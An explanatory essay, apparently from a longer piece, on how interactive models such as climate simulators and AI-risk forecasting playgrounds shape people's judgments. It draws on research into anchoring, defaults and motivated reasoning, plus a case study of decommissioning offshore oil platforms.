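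Participants became better at telling strong climate policies from weak ones, including popular weak ones such as planting trees. They also felt that the issue mattered more to them personally. Most interviewees said they had taken or planned some action, such as setting a carbon price inside their company. This evidence is closer to real decisions than anything known about users of AI models, but it is self-reported, and people who enjoyed the workshop may have been more likely to agree to an interview.

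The team had also studied a role-play built on En-ROADS in *Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (2025). Climate Interactive's *New Study* reports that results were consistent across participants with different political values. Climate Interactive and MIT Sloan developed the simulators, and members of both are among the researchers in all of these evaluations. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a controlled study by an outside team would be stronger evidence.

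### What the sliders do on their own

Psychologists in Germany compared using a model with looking at its output, in an experiment with 249 students at the University of Hagen. They randomly assigned the students to four groups. Three groups had eight minutes to find policies in En-ROADS that would limit warming to 1.5°C, with differing amounts of guidance. The fourth spent eight minutes studying two screenshots, one of the default settings and one of a solution. The comparison is almost the same as the choice between a playground and a written report.

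Students who used the simulator rated fuel taxes, renewable subsidies and energy efficiency lower than the screenshot group did, and carbon pricing and new zero-carbon technology higher. Using the simulator made no significant difference to their sense of urgency, worry, motivation to act or opinion of actual political proposals.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about 62 students in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least roughly half a standard deviation between users and non-users, which is larger than any of the average gains in World Climate. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 people in each of two groups. Still, the four groups' answers about urgency were so similar that a large effect is unlikely.

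Students who used the simulator were also more convinced that such tools help them judge climate policy, and this was the largest effect in the experiment. But they were also more likely than the screenshot group to wrongly name carbon removal as the most powerful measure, although current technology can remove only small amounts. The psychologists suspect that the students were frustrated by how little each policy achieved and began hoping for something different.

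The leaders in the 2026 workshops used the same simulator but came to see efficient buildings as a strong measure, while the students marked efficiency down. The leaders also became better at recognising that carbon removal does little in the near term. The comparison is imperfect, because the leaders were compared with their own earlier answers and the students with people who had seen a screenshot. But it suggests that what people learn from a model depends heavily on whether someone is there to explain a surprising result. *Narrative visualizations*, a review of ways to present risk data, warns that people may not engage with a simulation if they get too little or too much guidance, and that some click at random.

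Group events can change policy views in stricter tests. Researchers in France ran a randomised trial of a three-hour interactive climate workshop with 1,845 students. Support for costly measures, such as a tax on beef, was 7 percentage points higher among participants than in the control group. A smaller follow-up suggested that the effect might last at least six weeks.

### Reading unwelcome numbers

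The climate evidence comes mostly from people who were open to changing their minds, but psychologists have also studied how people with strong opinions respond to contrary evidence. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and criticized the other. Afterward, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

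Later research casts doubt on the second half of that result. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People generally moved a little towards the evidence they were shown, whichever side they had started on. For interactive AI risk models, the worry that users will judge evidence in a biased way is better supported than the worry that sceptics will become more sceptical.

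Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested whether skill with numbers protects people. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table. In one version it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not:

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 223 | 75 |
| No ban | 107 | 21 |

The correct comparison is between proportions. Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, but the largest number in the table makes the ban look effective. Other participants saw the column headings reversed, or the same figures presented as a trial of a skin cream. More numerate people did better on the skin cream version. On the gun version, people were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about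 45 among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when they dislike the quick answer.

The claim that people who are good with numbers are more prone to politically motivated reasoning has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce it, and Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. The users of AI playgrounds, who are mostly good with numbers, may therefore be no more prone to it than other people, though nothing here suggests that they are immune.

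An interactive model also lets people be selective in a way that a fixed table doesn't. Suppose a user tries five equally defensible settings, and each independently has an even chance of giving a result the user prefers. The chance that at least one does is 97%, compared with 50% for a single published result. A user who stops at that run and remembers it has done nothing that looks dishonest.

### The pull of the numbers already on the screen

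Default values may influence users who have no strong opinion. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, so an irrelevant number shifted the median guess by 36% of the difference between the two numbers. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four other anchoring questions in 36 samples, and all four gave effects larger than one standard deviation.

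Defaults also affect choices. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect size of 0.68. Most of the studies compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. Setting a slider is a different kind of choice, but in both cases people may keep a default because changing it takes effort or because they take it as advice.

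The AI Futures Model's default values changed from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, which could affect what visitors enter. Lifland had put the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder at 125 years, and Kokotajlo had put it at 3. With the same 36% pull toward the default, measured on a logarithmic scale, a visitor who would have said 20 years without seeing a default would enter about 39 years on the old site and about 10 on the new one. The effect on the forecast date would be small, because this input matters little when doublings get quicker. The same pull on the slider for the shape of the trend would matter much more.

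Moving towards a default can be reasonable. The wheel carried no information, but Kokotajlo's and Lifland's figures come from people who have thought about the question for years, so a newcomer does well to take them seriously. The final setting alone can't show whether a user has learned from the default or merely drifted towards it. A playground that asked for the user's own figure before revealing the default would at least show the size of the shift. Carlsmith's reviewers had read his figures before giving their own, so any shift in their estimates can't be measured this way.

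### Twenty of 22 organisations

The makers of the Analytica version of Carlsmith's argument offered a case in which a shared model ended a dispute. Southern California has 27 offshore oil and gas platforms near the end of their working lives, and their leases require the operators to remove them. Fish and other sea life have colonised the underwater structures. One option was to remove the platforms completely. Another, known as rigs-to-reefs, was to cut each one off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef, which is much cheaper.

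Max Henrion, Brock Bernstein and Surya Swamy built the model in Analytica for a study commissioned by the state, and describe it in *A Multi-attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (2015). It estimated how each option would affect matters such as cost, fish and air pollution, and interested groups could say how much they cared about each effect. Uncertainty about the effects mattered much less than disagreement over priorities, above all over how important it was to hold the oil companies to their original leases. They report a near-consensus in favour of partial removal. In 2010, California passed a law permitting it, with part of the savings going to the state.

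Henrion founded the company that sells Analytica, and the figure of 20 out of 22 comes from him or people close to him. No independent count seems to be available. The law is on public record, but laws pass for many reasons, and here the companies and the state both stood to gain money. The Environmental Defense Center, a Santa Barbara group, opposed the bill, and the dispute continued after it passed. More than a decade later, the state programme had not turned any platforms into reefs, and in 2023 federal regulators favoured complete removal.

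Even if the count is right, the groups may not have changed their minds about anything. Suppose, with invented scores, that partial removal scores higher on cost and sea life, while complete removal scores higher on honouring the lease. If only groups that give the lease more than 50% of the total weight prefer complete removal, then a group that gives it 5% and a group that gives it 45% both prefer partial removal. Groups that disagree widely about the weights can therefore make the same choice between two options, and they can learn this by using a model.

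The dispute over AI lacks most of what made this possible. California had to do something about platforms that were wearing out, and its legislature had the authority to decide. Engineers could estimate the cost of removing a steel tower, and divers could count the fish around it. People who use an interactive model to argue about AI risk usually have no joint decision to make, and there is no agreed way to measure the inputs that divide them, such as whether a capable AI would seek power. They compare dates or probabilities, which can differ between any two people, and they have no limited set of options that would lead people with different estimates to the same choice.

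Considering a specific choice would help some people who disagree about the risk. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and people agree that its drawbacks are as bad as a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. The rule would lower Carlsmith's 5% estimate by 0.5 percentage points, and the 20% estimate of the median concerned participant in the forecasting collaboration by 2 points. Both would support it without settling their fourfold difference. The median sceptic, at 0.12%, would see a reduction of about 0.01 points and oppose the rule, so the two camps would be back to arguing about the probability.
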